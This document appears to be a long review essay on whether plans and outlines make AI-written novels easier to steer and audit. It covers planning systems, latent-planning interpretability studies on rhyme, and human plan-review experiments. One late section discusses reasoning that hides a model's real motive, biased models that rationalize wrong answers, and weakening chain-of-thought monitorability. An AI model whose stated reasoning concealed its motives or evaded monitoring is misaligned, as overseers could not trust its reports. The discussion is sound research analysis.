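The more serious objection is that outlines are rigid. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems which finish the outline before writing can't adapt to what they discover as they write. A novelist might realize while writing the storm that Piet would be a better hero than Marta. A one-pass model can act on that idea immediately, while a model with a fixed outline has to ignore it or depart from the plan.

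Gu and colleagues rightly add that mistakes in an early outline spread to everything written from it, but mistakes in prose spread too. If a one-pass model gives Olsen the wrong job in chapter 1, it has to write the later chapters around the error or contradict itself. If the same error appears in an outline, an editor can correct it by changing one line before any chapter is written.

Revisable plans answer part of the objection. PLOTTER repairs its plan, a network of events, before writing the script. In one example, the character Elias went straight from a crushing defeat to leading the final battle. The critic models flagged the gap, and the program added three events in which Elias admits he was arrogant, makes peace with a partner, and finds a way to rally the crowd.

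PLOTTER's scripts had the most varied wording and the least repetition after three rounds of revision, the default. After five, they were worse on both measures than after one, and more of the proposed repairs broke the program's rules. PLOTTER finishes revising its plan before it writes, so it can catch an early mistake but can't use an idea that comes up in the middle of a scene.

WriteHERE, Xiong and colleagues' system, mixes planning with writing. It breaks a task into three kinds of smaller task (finding information, reasoning and writing) and can divide each one further when it reaches it. For the ferry story, it could wait until chapter 3 to work out how Marta survives, and then write the scene. WriteHERE outperformed earlier systems on every automatic measure, for both fiction and technical reports.

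This flexibility makes the plan less useful to a reviewer. An editor who wants to approve the ending before the writing starts may find that there isn't one yet. A sensible compromise is to fix the events the editor cares about, such as Olsen's resignation, and leave the rest open.

### Steering without a plan

Without a plan, a user can edit the finished text, change the request and start again, or ask for changes in a conversation. Editing the text is reliable but takes a lot of work in a novel, where one change may affect many chapters. Starting again may lose the parts the user liked. Conversation seems the most natural, but it can make the story worse.

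Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six models 160 short-story tasks in two ways. The model received either all the requirements at once or one requirement at a time over five to nine turns, responding after each. One task began with a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. Later instructions required second-person narration, the phrase "cold silicon dawn", a revelation that she is an android with a broken memory chip, and an ending in which she finds a hidden room full of sleeping children.

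The researchers scored only the final story, against the same requirements in both cases.

| Measure | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met (0 to 1) | 0.852 | 0.742 |
| Structure and coherence (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Craft (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Originality (1 to 5) | 2.45 | 2.53 |

The staged stories met fewer requirements and were less coherent. The missed requirements don't fully explain the lower coherence, because in 180 pairs where both stories met the same share of requirements, the staged ones still scored 0.24 points lower for structure. A story can include required elements, such as the android's broken chip and the sleeping children, without preparing the reader for them.

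Model judges gave these scores, but three people who read 50 of the pairs reached a similar result. Their average rating for structure was higher for the story written all at once in 35 pairs and for the staged story in 10. The readers often disagreed about individual scores, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a model working in stages patches each new requirement into the existing story when it should rethink the whole plot. They didn't test this, though they could have done so by asking the model to write a new outline after each instruction. If they are right, an outline might help even someone who prefers to work by conversation, because revising a few lines is easier than reorganizing a finished story.

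Neither version included a separate plan, but a request that specifies the narrator, the revelation and the ending partly serves as an outline. In practice, it makes sense to settle the main requirements before the model starts, or to combine later changes into one new request. The evidence comes from short stories by fairly small open models, and the results varied widely from model to model. On a combined measure of requirements and structure, Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score when the instructions came in stages, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%. A leading model might lose less, but a novel would also give it more to reorganize.

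### Do stronger models need plans less?

*ConWriter* argues that planning and memory help models that write unsteadily on their own but can interfere with stronger ones. Its results only partly support this, because DOME reduced errors as often for the steadiest of the three models as for the least steady. ConWriter's system helped all three, so the quality of the planning system seems to matter at least as much as the model's strength.

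Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. At 10,000 words, NstAgent's advantage over one-pass writing was smaller on Wan and Chen's stronger model than on their weaker one. PLOTTER's judge preferred its scripts to Dramatron's for their narrative in 74% of comparisons when GPT-4.1 wrote both, but in 48% when DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote both. However, Gu and colleagues still beat an updated DOC in 84% of comparisons with DeepSeek-R1. All of these systems plan, so the Dramatron result suggests at most that a reasoning model can do as well with a simple plan as with an elaborate one.

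Two of the original reasons for planning, getting past 2,000 words and remembering how a story began, have clearly weakened. But LongWriter-Zero still seems to benefit from reasoning before it writes, and all four coding models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse without a plan. Stronger models may do more of this planning themselves, which would make a separate planning program less useful for improving quality. Users would also have less to inspect, unless the model showed them its plan.

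People also ask stronger models for longer texts. In Wan and Chen's tests, the stronger model did about as well with a rolling summary as with NstAgent at 10,000 words, but not at 100,000. As models improve, the need for a plan or record may move to longer texts.

A direct test would give weak and strong models the same requests at several lengths, with and without the same plan, and with the same amount of computation for each version. None of these studies does that. Even if the plan stopped improving the text, an author might still want one, because a model can't determine from writing skill alone whether the author wants Olsen to resign or get away with it.

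## Is the written plan the one that shapes the text?

If stronger models do more planning internally, an editor could approve an outline while the model follows a different plan. The editor couldn't read this latent plan, because it exists only as patterns of numbers inside the network. Researchers look for latent plans by changing those numbers and seeing what happens to the text. They mostly use rhyming couplets, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, and a program can check whether it does.

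### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes a line or only when it reaches the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Jacopin explains in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

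An active feature may have no effect on the text, so the researchers tested the "rabbit" features by suppressing them. The model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers also suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from another poem at each position in the prompt in turn. This had an effect only at the line break. Across 25 other poems, injecting a word in this way made the line end with it 70% of the time.

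This is strong evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme early and writes toward it. How often it does this is uncertain. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment, since Anthropic hasn't released the model's internal numbers.

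### What counts as a latent plan

Earlier studies often treated any information about future text inside a model as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this is too generous. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, yet a researcher could easily predict its later numbers from its internal state. They require a representation that meets two conditions:

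1. It causes the model to write a particular word or idea later on (forward planning).
2. It also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or idea (backward planning).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin," a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". That meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

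Hanna and Ameisen's main example does meet both. They asked models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the description activates features for "accountant". Those features activate others that make the word "an" more likely, and the model writes "an" followed by "accountant". The model has to represent the noun in some form before it can choose the right article.

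To check this, the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero in cases the model had got right, which made the correct "an" less likely. In cases it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Because "a" is more common in English, a model can often get it right without planning.

Larger models were better at matching "a" or "an" to the word that followed. Hanna and Ameisen tested five models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The middle two did better, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Smaller models sometimes represented the upcoming word internally but didn't adjust the words before it to fit. In a similar test, they got the number of remaining dogs right but wrote "there are 1 dog".

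Planning "an accountant" means looking only a word or two ahead. Couplets require planning further ahead, and the evidence for that was weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, it used the first line to find the sound it had to match. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the earlier words in the second line didn't clearly prepare for it. The researchers found some features that prepared for short phrases, such as "in the night", but they conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the largest model they examined.

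Maar and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal state over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's state at a single token at the end of the first line. In one example, the first line ends in "brick", and Gemma 2 9B continues, "And stood for years, enduring every trick." With the change, the second line ends in "sun and rain".

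To test whether the line prepared for its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then asked each model to finish "And stood for years, enduring every". If the remaining words lead towards "trick", a model should choose that rhyme more often than chance, and all 23 models did.

The two studies may disagree partly because of how they tested for preparation. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the first line, so it could use that line to find a rhyme even if the second line hadn't prepared for one. Maar and colleagues removed the first line. Their result suggests that even small models prepare for a rhyme to some extent, though it doesn't show that they hold a plan throughout the line.

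### Where the rhyme is stored

A model can prepare for a rhyme without storing a plan, if it keeps looking back at the word it has to match. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by copying part of a model's internal state from one poem into another. One poem began with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other began with the same line but with "fear" as the last word. If copying the state at one position makes the "fright" poem rhyme with "fear", the model must be using the information there. One altered poem continued, "and hoped that someone would appear."

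They tried two positions: the last word of the first line and the line break after it. The table shows how often the rhyme changed in four of the 14 models they tested. Each figure is based on 100 completions.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. Partway through Gemma's layers, the information moved from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced nearly all of this transfer to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The other models relied on the last word throughout. Changing their internal state at that word may work much like changing the word in the prompt, so the effect of doing so is weak evidence of a stored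 plan.

Ma and Rui also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal state. In the largest model of each family, the probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but two of the three models didn't use that information there. Relying on such a probe could therefore mislead an auditor much as relying on an outline could, because the information may be correct and still not influence the text.

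Size alone doesn't determine which models use the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect there in Gemma 2 9B, but nobody has found one in very small models. Jacopin injected a new rhyme word at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 lines, the model wrote that word first and left the rhyme unchanged. Copying the entire internal state at the line break from another poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation.

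The same model may plan in one task and improvise in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so it seems to have improvised. But it planned in some programming tasks. While writing a command to sort a list by its second column, it already had a feature for the "1" that identifies that column. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

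### From a line to a novel

A novel's outline covers a far greater distance than a couplet. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is. Even a stated target gets harder to reach with distance. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model had to write sentences of a set length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The length was almost always exact for sentences of up to ten words, but at 24 words the typical error was nearly four words.

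Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence closest to the scale of a story in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four models write 2,000 stories, averaging about 12 important events each. A language model labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world, and an event could have more than one label. The researchers then trained probes to predict the labels of future events from a model's internal state.

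The probes did better than chance for at least four events ahead in a 12-event story. But the researchers also trained classifiers that saw only the text so far, and the probes reliably beat these only for the next event. Beyond that, the internal state gave no clear advantage over the text. A reader of the first two chapters of the ferry story can also guess that a confrontation is coming, because Piet has a ledger that could ruin Olsen. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that a signal about what may happen next can simply reflect the current situation.

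A model may also represent several possible continuations at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they never use. Finding a resignation among a model's internal features would therefore not show that Olsen will resign in the text.

Jung and colleagues also tried to steer stories through these internal signals. In one model, OLMo, they could raise the share of events that changed a relationship by 17 percentage points or lower it by 24. Stronger changes had larger effects but made some stories repetitive. In another model, Gemma, the share fell even when they tried to raise it, and much of the text broke down, even though the probes had worked best on that model. This control is much cruder than an outline. It might produce more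 quarrels and reconciliations, but it couldn't specify that Piet betrays Marta.

None of these studies shows a model representing a novel's ending while it writes chapter 1. They don't rule it out either, because they didn't test long texts, and today's leading models are more capable than the ones they examined. Planning also increased with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so results from small models may underestimate planning in larger ones.

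The short plans that researchers have found needn't conflict with an outline. If the outline has a fire destroy the ferry, the model can follow it by planning a sentence that ends in "smoke". A conflict would require something broader, such as a strong tendency to end stories happily. That tendency could come from a latent plan or from habits learned in training. An edit test would reveal the problem in either case, so an editor doesn't need to know the cause.

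Most of the models that Ma and Rui tested handled rhyme by looking back at an earlier word, and a model can use an outline in the same way. It doesn't have to keep the resignation in its internal state for 50,000 words if it can reread chapter 4 of the outline when it needs to. A written plan could therefore plausibly shape text over a much longer span than any known latent plan. But rereading a plan doesn't guarantee following it, since Zierstek's book-writing model kept attending to its plan even in chapters that followed it poorly.

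The text already written may also constrain a model more than anything it planned at the start. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), models produced a series of random samples. Their internal states predicted the next few tokens much better than later ones, but the predictions improved greatly as the models generated more text. If novels work similarly, an editor who changes the ending in chapter 20 has to work against 19 chapters that lead towards the old one.

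### What else can the writer draw on?

How much a plan reveals depends on what other information the model has when it writes. The plan may be its only source, it may come with the original request, or it may be reasoning the model wrote for itself.

If a program gives the ferry story's outline to a model that has never seen the request, the model can still leave events out or add details such as Marta's broken wrist. It can also have a storm sink the ferry because that's what usually happens in stories. But it has no competing version of this particular story to follow, so an ordinary edit test is enough to show whether the outline controls an event. Simple templates, like those Riedl and Young used to turn plans into English, leave even less room for other influences.

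Systems such as AgentWrite and NstAgent show the model the original request along with the outline. If both mention a storm, a storm in the text doesn't show which one the model used.

A useful edit test would therefore make the outline and the request disagree. The tester could change the storm to a fire in the outline alone, then in the request alone, then in both. If the ferry burns whenever the outline has a fire, whatever the request says, the outline controls the text. If it burns whenever the request has a fire, whatever the outline says, editing the outline has no effect. If it burns only when both have a fire, an editor has to change both. A plan can override a conflicting source. Narayan's summarizer made an obvious mistake by following an edited list of names, even though it still had the source article.

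A test that changes only outline details the request doesn't mention would be too easy to pass. The model might use the outline's new name for the ferry, since nothing in the request contradicts it, but still follow the request instead of the outline on how the story ends.

### Reasoning that a model writes for itself

When a model writes its own reasoning first, as LongWriter-Zero does, the same network produces both the plan and the text, with the request in its context throughout. The reasoning may guide the text, or it may justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

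Maar and colleagues point to experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers. The models often gave those answers with explanations that made them look reasonable. Maar and colleagues see this as a form of latent planning, since the answer must have influenced the explanation before the model stated the answer. They add that newer reasoning models do this too.

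Something similar could happen in fiction. Suppose the user mentions in the request that the publisher would like a sequel. The model leaves Olsen in office and writes in its reasoning that an unpunished villain suits the story's bleak tone. An editor who wants him to resign changes "bleak" to "hopeful" in the reasoning and has the model write the story again. Olsen stays in office because the model was keeping him for the sequel, which it never mentioned in its reasoning.

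The edit test would show that changing the tone doesn't change the ending, but it wouldn't identify the cause. To find the cause, the tester would have to keep the reasoning fixed and remove the remark about the sequel from the request. If Olsen then resigned, the remark had affected the text without passing through the reasoning. It is hard to know which remark to remove, though, because a long request contains many possible influences and the model's habits add more.

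If the editor instead writes "Olsen resigns" into the reasoning and Olsen resigns in the story, the edit has worked, but the editor still doesn't know what caused the original ending. An auditor who wants to know why the model keeps leaving villains unpunished may correct the stated reason and see no change in the next story.

A developer could remove some of these hidden influences by extracting the outline from the reasoning and giving it to a fresh copy of the model without the request. The remark about the sequel could then affect the text only through the outline, where the editor would at least see its effect. However, the fresh copy would also miss any useful detail that the outline leaves out.

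Safety researchers face the same problem with AI agents, whose written reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring that reasoning, but warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that developers' choices could make monitoring less useful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reported that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models tested.

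The stakes are much lower for a novel's outline, but developers of writing systems could run into a similar problem. If they rewarded a model for outlines that reviewers liked, without checking whether the text followed them, the outlines could become more appealing but less informative about the book.

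## Do people who review a plan catch more mistakes?

An outline is little use for auditing if reviewers like it but approve its mistakes. Studies of plan review often measure whether people liked a plan or felt in control, but a few also count the mistakes they caught. In the largest of these, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight.

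The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The researchers chose three tasks for which its plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. One group of participants could only watch. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could supervise the work by approving each action, sending feedback or choosing a different action. A fourth could both edit the plan and supervise the work.

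### Trust in a plan that couldn't work

Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. Some of this trust was reasonable, because the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still worked in 78% of fully automatic runs.

The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust. It put the user's two exchanges into a single step, but the agent took only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange unless somebody edited the plan. Of the people who could only watch, 89% trusted this plan. It looked complete because it mentioned both exchanges, and people could notice the problem only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent would use the plan. A similar problem could go unnoticed in an outline that put two events on one line if the writing system made one scene from each line.

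The table shows how people's involvement affected the plans and the results. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5. The ranges cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | Correct results: watching only | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
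| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing improved the worst plan, but it made all three correct plans worse on average and didn't help the other two flawed ones. People did pay attention to the plans, since 104 of the 121 who could edit changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, although the currency plan needed a step to be split.

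He et al. conclude that supervising the agent as it carried out the plan helped more consistently than editing the plan. The evidence is thin, because supervision made a statistically significant difference to the share of correct results only for the trip to Japan. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who supervised it sometimes noticed. Even with supervision, more than three-quarters of the trips were wrong.

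The plan for that trip was correct, so nobody could have found the mistake by reading it. Across the study, 235 of the 717 runs that started from a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result, and someone who checks only the plan will miss all of them.

### When reviewers see the answer

Reviewers have a better chance of catching mistakes in a robot puzzle, because everything they need to check the plan is on the screen. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Each person accepted or rejected two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, like Glaive, and was always right. The other three used a language model, and half of their plans were wrong.

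| Planner | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Classical planner | 88% |
| Language model | 76% |
| Language model with an explanation | 88% |
| Language model with a chance to revise the plan | 69% |

The classical planner's plans contained no mistakes, so its result doesn't measure whether people catch them. A person who accepted every plan would have scored 100% with the classical planner and 50% with the language model.

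The explanations' apparent benefit is misleading because the researchers wrote them by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was right before people gave their verdict. For example, one explanation said that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Even when given the answer, people got 12% of the verdicts wrong. A model's explanation of its own plan would probably help less, since it couldn't include a mistake the model failed to detect.

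To revise a plan, people instead chose a line, and the model rewrote the plan from there. They then trusted the planner slightly more than the ordinary language model (4.45 against 3.85 out of 7) but judged its plans slightly less accurately, though neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes five trials in which people overlooked an agent's mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Readers of an outline have even more reason to wait before calling something a mistake, because a strange event in chapter 3 may be a clue that chapter 8 explains.

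### Reviewing a plan for a piece of writing

The study closest to reviewing an outline is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Its 214 participants worked on five short writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. The draft always repeated the error.

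Before giving written feedback on the plan, some people had to answer questions about what it assumed, what would happen if an important step changed, or both. Everyone else just clicked a button to continue.

People who answered no questions were right about half the time. That is barely better than the 40% they would have got by approving everything, since two of the five tasks had no errors.

The evidence on whether the questions helped is less clear. In the main analysis, people who answered the question about assumptions were the most accurate. In the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group was the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for no questions and 58% for the question about changing a step. The appendix reverses the order of all four groups and the finding about which tasks were harder. The most likely explanation is that it counts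 wrong answers as right ones. If so, the adjusted figures would be 67% with the question about assumptions and 48% without questions. Either way, people without questions were right about half the time.

Ghosh and colleagues showed everyone both the plan and the draft, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the plan helped people find errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, five looked at the draft first and three looked at the plan only when they needed it.

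### What developers do with plans

Current coding tools often prompt a developer to approve a plan before the agent changes any code. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use such tools. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code, having already read the plan, which is risky because agents often depart from their plans.

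The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that picks out a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests and lets a reviewer comment on each one. Sixteen developers each used Waypoint to review a plan for one new feature and an ordinary coding agent's plan mode for another.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
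| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

These results are encouraging for steering because developers asked for more of the things that matter, and the agent did most of them. The last row needs some caution because the two sets of requests differed, and six of the seven requests the ordinary agents missed concerned testing or how to organise the work.

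The study is less useful as evidence about auditing. Felder and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so a longer list of comments doesn't show that reviewers missed fewer mistakes. Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint helped them understand what the agent would do, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The finished software passed all the researchers' tests in every run, including 16 in which the agent had no plan. But the tests weren't thorough, since one program passed them all without the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

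### Mistakes that people found, and where

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a plan for a data analysis and in a notebook, a document that combines code, charts and explanations. Twenty professionals at a technology company edited the plan and then wrote a critique of the notebook, both without AI. The analysis was supposed to show which employees used an AI assistant, but it left out everyone who didn't use it. Five errors appeared in both documents and three only in the notebook.

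| Planted error | People who found it in the plan | People who found it in the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out people who don't use the assistant | 12 | 5 |
| Measures use in only one way | 9 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not job levels | 10 | 9 |
| Draws a conclusion from any correlation above 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Uses an unsuitable chart | 4 | 4 |
| Chart's scale exaggerates tiny differences | – | 3 |
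| Code doesn't do what the text claims | – | 0 |
| Text never says that the analysis found no relationship | – | 0 |

People caught the five shared errors 39 times out of a possible 100 in the plan and 28 times in the notebook. This suggests that mistakes are easier to see in a plan, where there is less material around them. But the same people reviewed both documents, and the instructions listed the plan first, so reviewers may have been tired by the time they reached the notebook or reluctant to repeat themselves.

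People caught the errors that appeared only in the notebook three times out of a possible 60. To find them, people had to compare a claim with the code or figures behind it, just as a reader has to compare chapter 4, where Marta rows, with chapter 3, where she has a broken wrist, to notice the contradiction. A sound plan would not have helped with any of these errors.

Across all eight errors, the professionals made 24% of the possible catches when reviewing the plan and 19% when reviewing the notebook. They found some errors in one document that they had missed in the other, so over both reviews they made 34% of the possible catches and missed about two-thirds.

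### Ten minutes or six hours and forty minutes

At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes 6 hours and 40 minutes to read. A 2,500-word outline takes 10 minutes. The saving is so large that an outline can be worth checking even if it shows only a few of the faults. How many a reader catches depends on two things:

share of all faults caught = share visible in the outline × share of those the reader notices

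The percentages below are only arithmetic, not estimates from any study.

| Faults visible in the outline | Reader notices 25% of them | Reader notices 50% | Reader notices 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

A careless reader catches more faults in an outline that reveals many of them than a careful reader catches in an outline that reveals few. This is a reason to put more detail into an outline, up to the point where it takes too long to read. The detailed plans that Zierstek's model writes would take about two hours to read.

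To compare ways of reviewing a novel, suppose it would contain 50 faults if nobody checked anything. All the numbers here are invented. Twenty of the faults, such as the ledger that sinks with the ferry, are visible in the outline. Ten more each appear within a single passage of the prose, and 20 are contradictions between distant passages. A reader notices half of the faults visible in the outline and 30% of the faults in any prose they read. The author corrects whatever the reader finds in the outline before the system writes the novel.

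| Method | Reading time | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Outline, then ten random passages of 1,000 words | 50 minutes | 10.4 |
| Outline, then ten pairs of 500-word passages chosen by a program | 50 minutes | 14 |
| Whole text only | 6 hours 40 minutes | 15 |
| Outline, then whole text | 6 hours 50 minutes | 22 |

Reading ten random passages adds very little chance of catching a contradiction between distant parts of the book. The passages cover a tenth of the book, so each half of the contradiction has a 10% chance of being included, and the chance of including both is only about 1%. The passages are more useful for checking whether the prose broadly follows the outline. If several of them don't follow it, the reader has a good reason to read more.

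Smaller samples miss many errors even in short documents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which used an AI reviewer instead of people, reports that the reviewer caught 32% of defective drafts when it could look up one fact, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine.

The chosen pairs do better because the reader sees both halves of a possible contradiction side by side. The example assumes that an automated auditor picks the pairs, that half of them contain a real contradiction, and that the reader recognises 80% of those. Under these assumptions, the reader finds four more faults for 40 minutes of reading. Better displays can also help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors in an agent's work faster with a redesigned interface.

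Reading the whole text catches more faults than any other single method, but it takes about 27 minutes per fault, compared with one minute for checking the outline. Checking the outline first is still worthwhile for someone who intends to read everything, because it catches seven additional faults in ten minutes.

Several of these assumptions overstate how much reviewing an outline helps. An outline leaves out many of the small facts and dates that stories tend to get wrong. If it showed only five of the 50 faults, a reviewer would catch two or three. Correcting the outline also prevents a fault only if the prose follows the correction. If that happened 75% of the time, ten catches would prevent seven or eight faults. Some corrections also make a plan worse, as they did with the sound plans in the study by He and colleagues.

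However, the example counts every fault equally. An impossible ending matters more than a change in a minor character's eye colour, and it is more likely to show in an outline. Fixing it there also takes much less work than fixing it in the full draft.

The 30% rate for prose may be too high. The hurried novelists in Li and colleagues' study managed 17.1%. At that rate, reading the whole novel would catch eight or nine faults, fewer than the ten-minute check of the outline would.

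### An experiment with long stories

None of these studies had people look for faults in a long story with and without its plan. In the test where people edited DOC's outlines, nobody counted the mistakes they found.

A suitable experiment could use stories of 20,000 words, which take 80 minutes to read. The researchers would plant 20 faults in each story. Half would also be visible in the outline, and half would appear only in the prose. Readers would be divided at random into four groups, with 100 minutes each:

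- **Text only:** These readers would show how many faults people find without help.
- **Text and outline:** They would also have the plan that the system used.
- **Text and state record:** Each entry in the record would link to the passage it came from.
- **Text and synopsis:** They would have a summary of the finished story, as long as the outline but written afterwards.

The time limit should include reading the extra document, because otherwise the people who read it would get more time overall. With 30 people in each group, the experiment would take 200 hours of reading, which is feasible for a research team.

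The researchers should count the planted faults each person finds and the sound passages they wrongly report, and record how long they take. They should also score the half of the faults that the outline shows separately from the other half, because an overall score could hide a difference between them. Readers with an outline might find more of the faults it shows but fewer of the others, if a tidy outline makes them less suspicious of the prose.

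A second round with a 30-minute limit would be closer to how busy editors work. Nobody could finish the story in that time, so readers would have to choose which chapters to check, and an outline might be most useful for that.

The synopsis group matters because any overview of a long story may help people find their way around it. If readers with a synopsis caught as many faults as readers with the outline, an auditor wouldn't need the system to plan, because a program could write a synopsis of any finished novel, even one that a model had written in one pass.
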